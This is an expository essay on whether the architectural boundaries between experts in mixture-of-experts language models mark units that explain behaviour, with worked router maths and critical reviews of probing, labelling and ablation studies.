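# Does Architectural Modularity Imply Explanatory Modularity in Neural Networks?

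## What routing boundaries are and what an explanatory module would be

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network in which some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each word, a small component called the router picks a few experts to process it. MoE is now the usual design for large language models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten top-ranked models with a public architecture all used it at the time.

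Engineers set the boundaries between experts in such a network before training begins. Each expert is a sub-network, and the name doesn't establish what it does. If each expert did one recognizable job, a list of the experts that ran would explain much of why the model wrote what it wrote. Researchers disagree about whether the boundaries can be used this way. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that the architecture makes it intuitive to see each expert as a unit of specialization, and they call the real nature of that specialization controversial.

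### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, a list of $d$ numbers known as its hidden state. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update back. The running sum is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it:

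$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$. $\Delta r_{\text{attn}}$ is the update from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. $\Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$ is the update from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A "dense" model has one feed-forward network per layer and uses all of it on every token. An MoE model replaces that network with $N$ smaller ones, called experts.

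Suppose a token has just been through attention. The layer first rescales its hidden state to a standard size; call the result $h$. The router then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $R$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns:

$$s = Rh$$

The entry $s_i$ is the score of expert $i$. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this single linear map as the standard router in open-weight MoE language models. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set $S$, and turns their scores into weights that sum to one:

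$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad g_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Only the chosen experts run. Their weighted outputs form the layer's update, which goes back into the residual stream:

$$\Delta r_{\text{ffn}} = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

$E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, also a vector of $d$ numbers. The expert usually computes it as $E_i(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h]$, where the three $W$s are the expert's own weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that shrinks most negative numbers towards zero. The entries of the vector in square brackets are the expert's neurons.

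For example, with four experts, $k = 2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises from 0.1 to 1.1, expert 3 abruptly replaces expert 2. Common variations in real models include adding noise before routing, computing the weights with another function, and including a shared expert that runs on every token (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*).

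The router selects experts using a small number of dot products, but each selected expert receives all of $h$, including information the router did not use. Routing happens again at every layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 48 of these layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each. One token therefore passes through 384 experts, and a single layer allows about 1.4 trillion different selections.

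### Why designers drew the boundaries

The modern form of the layer comes from a Google Brain paper with an engineering aim, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). A network's capacity to absorb information depends on how many parameters it has, but a dense network uses every parameter on every example, so adding parameters adds computation. Activating only a few experts per example lets the network gain parameters without a matching increase in computation. The team trained language models that each used roughly the same computation, about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word, and varied the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping 4 active. With only four experts, all always active, the model did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same computation. With 4,096, it reached a perplexity 24% lower (perplexity measures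 how badly a model predicts the next word).

The size of an expert also had little to do with meaning. Graphics processors do arithmetic much faster than they branch, so the team switched large chunks of the network on and off together. They also gave each expert a wide hidden layer so that computing would take longer than sending data between machines. The router then settled on the same few experts, because the ones it favored trained faster and so were chosen more often. To counter this, Shazeer and colleagues summed the weights the router gave each expert over a batch of examples, and penalized the squared spread of those sums relative to their mean. This penalty pushes towards equal shares of work, but there is no particular reason to expect the natural divisions of language to be equal.

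Later models also add parameters without using more of them per token. In a set of test models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), each token uses 81.8 million parameters, while the total grows from 81.8 million in the dense version to 764.6 million with 256 experts. This saves only arithmetic. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the parameters must still be held in memory, and reports expert pools of 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2.

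*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a full parameter count, from which we can calculate how much of the model lies within expert boundaries. Each of its 23 MoE layers has 128 routed experts of about 10 million parameters and one shared expert twice that size. Together, these experts hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters, or 94%. Each token uses six routed experts per layer plus the shared one, about 6% of the expert parameters. So if expert boundaries did explain behavior, the explanation would cover nearly the whole model.

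The table compares that model with the two open models whose sizes appear in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* and with Mistral AI's model, using the developer's figures from *Mistral Small 4*. Routing sparsity is the number of experts chosen divided by the number available, so a smaller value means sparser routing.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts chosen / available | Routing sparsity |
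|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B | 3.6B | 4 / 32 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 8 / 128 | 0.063 |
| Indic-first reasoning model | 31.7B | 3.3B | 6 / 128 | 0.047 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B | 6B | 4 / 128 | 0.031 |

Experts may still specialize as a by-product. Shazeer and colleagues reported that their experts tended to specialize by syntax and meaning, and Mistral AI advertises its 128 experts as "enabling efficient scaling and specialization". But the boundaries between experts were drawn to limit computation, and any claim that they help explain the network needs separate evidence.

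### Features, superposition and polysemantic parts

Interpretability researchers describe the contents of a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is French or that a bracket is still open. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in their activations. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and when directions are perpendicular, reading one feature never picks up another. Networks seem to store many more than $d$ features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. A simple example is three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Reading along the first direction gives 1 when only the first feature is present, but −0.5 when only one of the others is. If the three rarely occur together, these errors do little harm, and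 the network can represent three features in two dimensions.

Superposition makes a network harder to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) treats it as the cause of polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Both terms also apply to larger parts of a network, such as experts. An expert with a thousand monosemantic neurons is still polysemantic if their concepts are unrelated, and *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the features that best predict an expert's selection span many separate topics.

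### Three kinds of module

*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines a modular system, in general, as one that divides into relatively independent subsystems that can be copied and recombined. For neural networks, it defines modularity by the pattern of connections. The term has other senses too, and much of the dispute over experts comes from switching between them.

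An architectural module is a part whose boundary is set by the network's design, so an expert is an architectural module regardless of what it learns. A functional module performs one function and can be disrupted without disrupting other functions. An explanatory module is a part with a short description that predicts when it acts and what it contributes to behavior.

Modules that are separate in a network's architecture may not function separately. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites earlier experiments by Béna and Goodman in which two modules did not always process information separately, even when the connections between them were extremely sparse. A part with a single function can also lack a short explanation. Suppose a part of a model only stores ten thousand birthdays. Removing it would leave the rest of the model intact, but knowing that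 it "stores birthdays" lets us predict only when it acts. To learn which date it will supply, we have to examine its contents. An explanatory module also need not follow the architecture, since a group of neurons scattered over twenty experts might have a good short description.

Three tests let us check whether something is an explanatory module. They combine requirements that appear separately in the literature, and no author cited here proposes them as a set.

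*Description.* A short description of the part, written from some examples, should predict both when the part acts on new text and what it does. Lange and colleagues trained simple image classifiers and grouped the units of each hidden layer in two ways, by how they responded to inputs and by how they affected outputs. Different measures of the same kind usually agreed on the groups, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. These were small, fully connected networks, not language models, but the same concern applies directly to MoE layers, where the router determines when an expert runs and the expert's weights determine what it adds. A label based only on routing records describes when the expert runs, but not what it adds. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero.

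*Intervention.* Changing a part should change its own function and spare others. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a component or setting it to zero and seeing what breaks. The strongest result is a double dissociation, a pattern familiar from brain damage, in which losing part A harms only function A and losing part B harms only function B. Lange and colleagues quote the engineer Hod Lipson's version of the underlying idea, that a part is less modular the more its effect on the system depends on things outside it. Suppose two parts have activities $a$ and $b$. If the output is $a + b$, a unit change in $a$ always changes the output by one. If the output is $ab$, the same change alters the output by $b$, so the first part's effect depends on the state of the second. The second derivative $\partial^2(\text{output})/\partial a\,\partial b$ measures this dependence, and is 0 for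 the sum and 1 for the product.

*Economy.* One should be able to explain a behavior by naming a few parts, without examining their internals. For example, "The model closed the bracket because this expert wrote a closing bracket." A list of all 384 experts that a token passed through in Qwen3-30B-A3B would not meet this criterion, even with an accurate label on each, because the reader would still have to work out how their contributions combine.

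A part can pass one test and fail another. For example, a label might describe the tokens an expert receives very well, yet removing that expert might damage five unrelated skills, or damage nothing because other experts compensate.

### Simon's near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained when a system can be described adequately by naming its parts, without examining their internals. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside them. In such a system, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behavior depends on theirs only in aggregate.

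Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After some hours, the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. After some days, it is the same throughout the building. The table gives the heat flow between cubicles per degree of temperature difference, for two of the three rooms in Simon's illustration. A dash means that two cubicles share no wall.

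| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | – | 2 | – |
| A2 | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | – | 100 | – | – | 2 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 100 |
| B2 | – | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

Counting each pair once, the links inside rooms add up to 300 and the links between rooms add up to 6. This is why one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building once the temperature within each room has settled. We can then treat each room as a unit, without measuring each cubicle separately.

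Network scientists score such a division with a modularity measure that Amer and Maul take from the physicist Mark Newman:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the link between items $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the sum of the links of item $i$, $m$ is the sum of all links, and $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 when the two items are in the same group and 0 otherwise. $Q$ compares the links inside groups with those expected by chance. The division into two rooms above scores 0.43, and no division into two groups can score above 0.5. If all five cubicles exchanged heat equally, the same division would score −0.12. The formula accepts any table of links, but a high score for a table of wiring does not show whether a table of effects on the output would also score high.

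Simon allowed an exception for economies, where one subsystem, consumption, has strong links to most of the others. The residual stream is an obvious candidate for the same role in a transformer, since every expert reads from it and writes to it. Simon also did not settle whether people understand the world because it is built in nearly separate parts, or whether they notice only the parts of it that are. Researchers who look for experts they can label and report the ones with good labels have the same problem, because they may be noticing only the experts that are easy to understand.

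### What "implies" can mean

Whether architectural modularity implies explanatory modularity depends on how strongly we read "implies." If it means that the experts in any network must be explanatory modules, the claim is false. Suppose we replace every expert in an MoE layer with a copy of the first. The router and the boundaries between experts remain, but the weights $g_i$ sum to one, so the layer outputs $E_1(h)$ whichever experts the router picks. No expert has a function of its own. Developers encounter a milder version of this problem in practice. Wang and colleagues describe how teams monitor training for experts that converge on redundant representations.

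A weaker and more interesting claim is that ordinary training usually produces explanatory experts, even though it isn't designed to. Testing this requires measurements across many models, with dense networks for comparison, because a single model can neither establish nor refute it. On the third reading, the claim is only that designers can achieve the match on purpose, through a training objective or an architecture that rewards it. One convincing success would establish this, provided the loss in performance was tolerable.

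There are four competing views on the second and third readings. Herbst and colleagues hold that sparse routing by itself makes experts interpretable, with each expert performing a narrow task such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Wang and colleagues reply that a linear router only sends similar hidden states to similar experts, so patterns of expert use are as hard to interpret as the hidden states. The third view is that explanatory units exist but span several experts. Ye and colleagues find them in expert paths, the sequences of experts that tokens pass through across layers, while Zhou and colleagues find them in sets of neurons spread over several experts. The fourth view is that expert boundaries explain behavior only when training is designed to make them do so. Researchers are building a growing number of MoE-style networks on this premise, designing them for interpretability from the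 start.

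## The view that expert boundaries mark units that explain behavior

The neurons of a dense feed-forward layer have to represent every concept the layer handles. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so if those tokens have something in common, it needs to represent fewer concepts and can give more of them their own neuron. Herbst and colleagues made this argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 and cited toy models in which superposition fell as routing became sparser.

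They then move from neurons to whole experts. If most neurons in an expert respond to a single concept each, and the router activates the expert only for related inputs, then the expert's total output to the residual stream should perform one task that a person can describe. They call this combination "modular monosemanticity". They argue that the combined output of a dense layer instead mixes thousands of unrelated computations.

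If this view is right, large models take much less work to understand. Its proponents closely study OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 experts in all, which contain about a million neurons. A person could read 1,024 labels in an afternoon. The standard tool for finding concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It has to be trained separately for every layer, whereas experts are already part of the model. The claim also covers ordinary MoE models, not only those built to be readable, such as MoE-X, which *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces.

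### Probing experts one neuron at a time

Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probing to compare experts with dense layers. The technique, from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept.

Take the concept "this token is a superscript in a LaTeX formula" (LaTeX is a markup language for mathematical text). The researchers collect 5,000 tokens, half of them superscripts, and run the model on them. For each neuron $j$ they record its activation $n_j$ and compute how far its average differs between the two halves:

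$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[n_j \mid \text{superscript}] - \mathbb{E}[n_j \mid \text{not a superscript}]\,\right|$$

They keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. On 75% of the tokens they train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs those $k$ activations to predict whether a token is a superscript. On the other 25% they measure its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of superscripts it finds) as $2PR/(P+R)$. They repeat this for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. If one neuron does as well as 64, the concept has its own neuron, whereas a score that keeps rising with $k$ means the concept is spread over many neurons.

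A high score at $k = 1$ shows that a single neuron responds to the concept, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron responds only to that concept. Suppose a neuron fires on every superscript and also on an unrelated word that makes up 1% of the other tokens. Its F1 score is still 0.995. With ten such words, it is still 0.95.

The study covers six MoE models, six dense models and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 elements of computer code and 10 surface properties of text, such as an initial capital. For every concept and every $k$, the researchers trained probes on each layer of a dense model and on each expert in each layer of an MoE model, and kept the best result. Where possible, they paired models that use a similar number of parameters per token, such as OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-1B.

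In each pair, the MoE model scored higher than the dense model on nearly every concept, in all four categories. The gap was widest at $k = 1$, where experts often reached near-perfect scores and dense models scored poorly. The MoE models' scores also varied much less between concepts.

Total size doesn't account for the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion parameters per token but has 7 billion in total, so Herbst and colleagues also compared it with OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters on each token. OLMoE still scored significantly higher. However, the two models come from separate training runs, and the comparison does not control for what text they were trained on or for how long.

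Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 2 of 8 experts (a ratio of 0.25), scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a ratio of about 0.06. The researchers plot this trend on a scale that runs only from 0.90 to 1.00, so the differences are small. The two models also come from different companies and have experts of different sizes, with 14,336 neurons per expert in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3.

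The bigger problem is how the study selects the highest-scoring layer or expert for each concept. It chooses from 32 layers in OLMo-7B, but from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3. Each expert is also tested on fewer tokens, because the researchers keep only those that the router sent to it. An OLMoE expert that receives an average share keeps 625 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing. Scores from small test sets vary more by chance, so the highest of a thousand such scores is likely to be inflated. The paper describes a training set and a test set, but no third set for selecting the layer or expert.

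The last column gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. It shows the best score that luck alone would produce if every candidate in every model had a true accuracy of exactly 90%, candidates erred independently, and tokens spread evenly over the experts.

| Model | Candidates per concept | Test tokens per candidate | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 0.92 |
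| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 0.94 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 1.00 |

Even if the parts of these four models were equally good, luck would put the models in the order that the sparsity account predicts. The real effect is probably smaller, because real candidates vary a lot in quality and only a few are close enough to the best to score highest by luck. But the comparison with OLMo-7B doesn't remove this bias. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for it either, because they reflect variation between concepts, and the bias tends to raise every concept's score.

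Filtering the tokens can also unbalance the two classes. On a balanced sample, a probe that always predicts yes gets an F1 score of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are superscripts, the same probe gets 0.95. The researchers balanced their samples before filtering and don't mention rebalancing. If they didn't, the search for the best expert would favor experts that the router sends mostly tokens of the target class, whatever their neurons do.

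The router's sorting is arguably part of what makes experts readable, but the probe then measures the router and the expert together, and only on the tokens the router sends to that expert. An expert that receives a fifth of all superscripts can get a perfect score while other experts handle the rest. A fairer test would divide dense layers into as many random groups of neurons as there are experts, and probe those groups on equally small samples with the same balance of classes. Until someone runs that test, the probing results are consistent with experts having cleaner neurons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

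### Labels for whole experts

Labeling an expert requires text on which it has an effect. A selected expert may add almost nothing to the residual stream, so Herbst and colleagues rank text by the length of the expert's weighted output, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$, which measures how far the expert moves the stream. They ran each model on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, in snippets of 32 tokens, and kept the 40 snippets with the highest peak output length for each expert.

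A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then read 20 of the 40 snippets, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The tokens came from the logit lens, which multiplies a network's internal vector by its final output matrix to show which tokens the vector favors. The same language model, acting separately as a scorer, received the label, ten of the remaining snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the same layer, and had to decide which snippets fit the label.

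The researchers did this for about 1,100 experts, covering every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of a third MoE model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9, while a scorer that accepts every snippet gets 0.67. Herbst and colleagues attribute Qwen3's higher scores to its sparser routing and ERNIE's lower scores to denser routing. But by their own count, ERNIE activates 6 of 66 experts (0.09) and OLMoE activates 8 of 64 (0.125). ERNIE's routing is therefore sparser than OLMoE's, and three models that differ in so many ways are weak evidence for a trend.

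The scores show that most labels fit an expert's peaks. But the 40 snippets come from about 62,500, or fewer than one in a thousand, whereas an average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight. *RouterInterp* instead tests whether a language model can predict from an explanation whether the router will select the expert. Its explanations of OLMoE's experts scored 0.60 on average. The two methods differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but labels that fit peaks well could still predict ordinary routing poorly.

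Many labels are also nearly interchangeable. In layer 4 of ERNIE, the label of expert 32 is "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns", and that of expert 38 is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms". At least ten other labels in the layer are similar. Someone who knows all of them still can't predict which experts will run in the middle of an unfamiliar surname. A few labels combine unrelated triggers. Expert 24 in the same layer responds to parts of taxonomic names and to the word "created" in Wikipedia metadata, so an expert can have a description without having a single function.

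Four of the five failed labels that Herbst and colleagues examined were too narrow. For instance, Gemini described an expert in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. The scorer accepted only one of the ten genuine examples, because most of them involved ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The researchers blame the labeller, which is plausible because the expert does seem to predict verbs in general. The fifth label is harder to fix. That expert is active on tokens that follow "up", "off", "of" or "we", as in "upholstered" and "Wehrmacht". This description is accurate, but it reads more like a list than a function.

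### Domains, tokens or tasks

Researchers were arguing about what experts specialize in long before anyone labelled hundreds of them. According to Herbst and colleagues, OLMoE's developers and the DeepSeek team described experts that specialize in broad domains, such as biology or code, whereas the developers of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that experts respond mainly to particular tokens and to syntax.

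Herbst and colleagues say both accounts are incomplete and describe experts as fine-grained task specialists. In their view, an expert may work only within one domain, but it performs a particular operation there. One OLMoE expert, for example, continues chemical names after a piece such as "amine". An ERNIE expert responds to conjunctions and promotes likely continuations, such as "like" after "boots and the". The narrowest example is a Qwen3 expert for the administrative geography of Iran. Some experts look like domain specialists, including one in OLMoE that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

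To check this without relying on labels, they sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, using anywhere from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared each expert's distribution over the clusters, $P_i$, with the average for its layer, $Q$:

$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. $S_i$ is 0 for an expert that matches the layer average and 1 for an expert that shares no clusters with it. Their plots show $S_i$ minus the score that a random expert with the same number of tokens would get. They calculate an input score from the tokens the router sends to the expert and an output score from the tokens the expert promotes. The table shows the three OLMoE experts they examined most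 closely.

| Expert | Short form of label | Label's F1 score | Input score, 10 → 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 → 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX formulas | 1.00 | 0.012 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing game terms | 0.82 | 0.028 → 0.102 | 0.106 → 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.88 | 0.112 → 0.176 | 0.033 → 0.130 |

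In OLMoE's late layers, output scores were far higher with narrow clusters than with broad ones, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that experts specialize in tasks rather than domains. But part of the rise comes from how the score is calculated. Merging clusters can lower this kind of divergence but never raise it, so scores tend to grow as clusters get finer, whatever the expert does. The broad clusters also don't necessarily correspond to subjects. One of the ten consists of word stems, so a low score at that level is weak evidence against an expert for biology.

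The LaTeX expert receives all kinds of tokens and mostly promotes closing brackets. The game expert receives mainly common words such as "and" and "of", at points where game jargon is likely to follow, and promotes words such as "raid" and "spell". Both experts' outputs are much more distinctive than their inputs, which supports the idea that each expert performs a task. But both receive close to the layer's average mix of tokens, which fits poorly with the premise that the router gives each expert a coherent family of inputs. The surrounding text may still be distinctive in ways that counting tokens can't detect.

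A label can score high and still misdescribe an expert's function, as the expert for Asian and African names shows. Its label scored 0.88, but on closer examination Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to fragments such as "iy" and "aw" and promotes other fragments that look similar. They concluded that it detects spelling patterns and is not sensitive to meaning. This expert therefore fits the older token account better than the new one.

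### From labels to effects

A label can fit an expert's peaks even if the expert has no influence on what the model writes. Herbst and colleagues therefore used direct logit attribution to test whether labels also predict an expert's contribution to the output. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final state of the residual stream by a vector for that word. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the score splits into one term per component. A rescaling step before the output makes this split inexact, so the researchers replaced that step with a linear approximation.

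The researchers chose ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 new test cases from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked each expert against the other 63 in its layer by contribution to the target word. As a control, they tested the same experts on cases written for other experts in the layer.

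In most matched cases, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. In 80% of control cases, the router did not select it. Only eight experts run per token in OLMoE, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. The control result is also close to chance, since an average OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens. However, the experts did run consistently on the matched cases, so someone who knew only the label could write new text that activated the right expert. This meets part of the description test.

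However, the test only checks each expert on text chosen to fit its label. It doesn't check whether the label still fits when the expert runs on other text, so an expert with five unrelated functions could pass with a label for any one of them. The test included the expert with the misleading label, using phrases such as "The bustling streets of Tokyo, Japan". A good result on that phrase would be consistent with either description of the expert.

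Attribution also falls short of the intervention test, because it doesn't involve removing experts. An expert may contribute more to a word than any other in its layer and still be dispensable. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts from OLMoE at single token positions, starting with those that had the highest routing weights. In the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, equivalent to a fall of less than about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431 nats, a fall of about 35%. Two of the three layers in the attribution test, 4 and 9, lie in the range where removal did little harm. These are averages, so an expert could still be vital for a few words. Herbst and colleagues themselves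 recommend checking labels with ablations.

Removing experts gives better evidence that they are useful units. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the router weighted more heavily in languages where the model answered correctly than in languages where it failed. They filtered out experts active for many questions, switched off the rest, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked the question again.

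GLM-4.5-Air now got 48.0% of its previously correct answers wrong, and Qwen3-30B-A3B got 35.5% wrong. When the researchers instead switched off experts identified for a different question, the figures were only 7.3% and 7.4%, barely more than for random experts. The damage was therefore specific to the question, as the intervention test requires.

This supports treating the expert as a unit for intervention more than as a unit of explanation. Bandarkar and colleagues found the experts by comparing routes, and no label predicted which ones would matter. A single fact involved a group of experts spread across many layers, and most answers stayed correct without the group. Raising the router's scores for the same experts, so that the model would use them more, didn't help either. They suggest that the experts can retrieve a fact only if earlier layers have already put the right information into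 the hidden state.

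## The view that routing only reflects how hidden states are arranged

If experts depend on earlier layers, the hidden state may account for much of what looks like specialization. Wang and colleagues argue this for MoE models in general. Because the router is linear, it must give similar hidden states similar scores. An expert may seem to specialize in biology only because the model gives biology tokens similar hidden states, which the router then sends to that expert. On this account, specialization comes from how the model arranges its representations, and the boundary between experts merely follows that arrangement.

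### A limit on how far scores can differ

Their first proposition makes this exact. Take two tokens with hidden states $h$ and $h'$, and let $R$ be the router's matrix. Then

$$\lVert Rh - Rh'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h-h')\rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I-\Pi)(h-h')\rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. $\Pi$ is a projection that keeps the directions that capture most of the hidden states in a sample of text and discards the rest. $\lVert \Pi(h-h')\rVert$ is the distance between the two tokens along the kept directions, and $\lVert R\Pi\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a distance. The last term is the difference in scores that comes from the discarded directions, which is small if hidden states barely vary along them.

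Suppose hidden states have two entries and lie mostly along the first axis, so $\Pi$ keeps only the first entry. Three experts have the router rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the layer picks the one with the highest score. A token at (3, 0.1) gets scores of 3, 0.1 and −3, and a token at (2.8, 0.2) gets 2.8, 0.2 and −2.8, so both go to expert 1. The distance between the two lists of scores is 0.30. The tokens are 0.2 apart along the first axis, the router can stretch that distance by a factor of at most 1.41, and the second axis contributes 0.1, so the bound is 1.41 × 0.2 + 0.1 ≈ 0.38.

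This is a theorem, so no experiment could contradict it, but it only limits how far apart the scores can be. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences were far below the bound. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted the distances directly, for pairs of tokens from 16 web passages in the middle layer of five pretrained models. In all five, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores.

The pattern also held for whole passages. Among 100 general web passages and 100 mathematical ones, passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states, which offers a simple explanation for the experts specialized by domain that earlier researchers reported. A word's hidden state also depends on its context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, "apple" used mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code, but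 the overlap fell in later layers.

### Different hidden states can share experts

Wang and colleagues call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their own plots contradict the claim that it is necessary. The points form a triangle because hidden states that are close have close routing scores, while those that are far apart may have scores that are close or far apart.

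If we replace the second column of the example router with zeros, its rows become (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0). Tokens at (3, 4) and (3, −4) then get identical scores of 3, 0 and −3, even though they are 8 apart. Real routers reduce a vector with a thousand or more entries to one score per expert, so many changes to the hidden state leave every score unchanged. Tokens with different scores can also share an expert, as when the original router sends both (3, 0.1) and (9, 0.1) to expert 1.

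The sufficient half also has a gap, because the proposition limits the scores but not which experts are selected. The original router sends (1, 0.99) to expert 1 and (0.99, 1) to expert 2, although the two points are nearly identical. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes this instability, in which a tiny change near a tie switches the active experts. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) points out that the switch may have little effect on the layer's output if the swapped experts have little weight.

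Near-ties seem to be common for the lower-ranked experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the main 1,200 of the hidden state's 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only have reordered the selected experts. Still, the directions they removed count as negligible under the proposition.

### Load balancing and what tokens share

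The second proposition concerns the training penalty on uneven shares of work. Suppose each token's hidden state is $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is a part that all tokens share and $\xi_t$ is a part of its own that averages to zero. For $T$ tokens and $N$ experts, Wang and colleagues use a simplified penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(Rh_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N^2}\left\lVert R\mu - \overline{R\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

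Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and $\overline{R\mu}$ is the average entry of $R\mu$. The approximation holds when scores are small, because softmax is then nearly linear and the individual parts $\xi_t$ cancel out. The penalty disappears when every entry of $R\mu$ is the same. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score and does not affect which expert is chosen.

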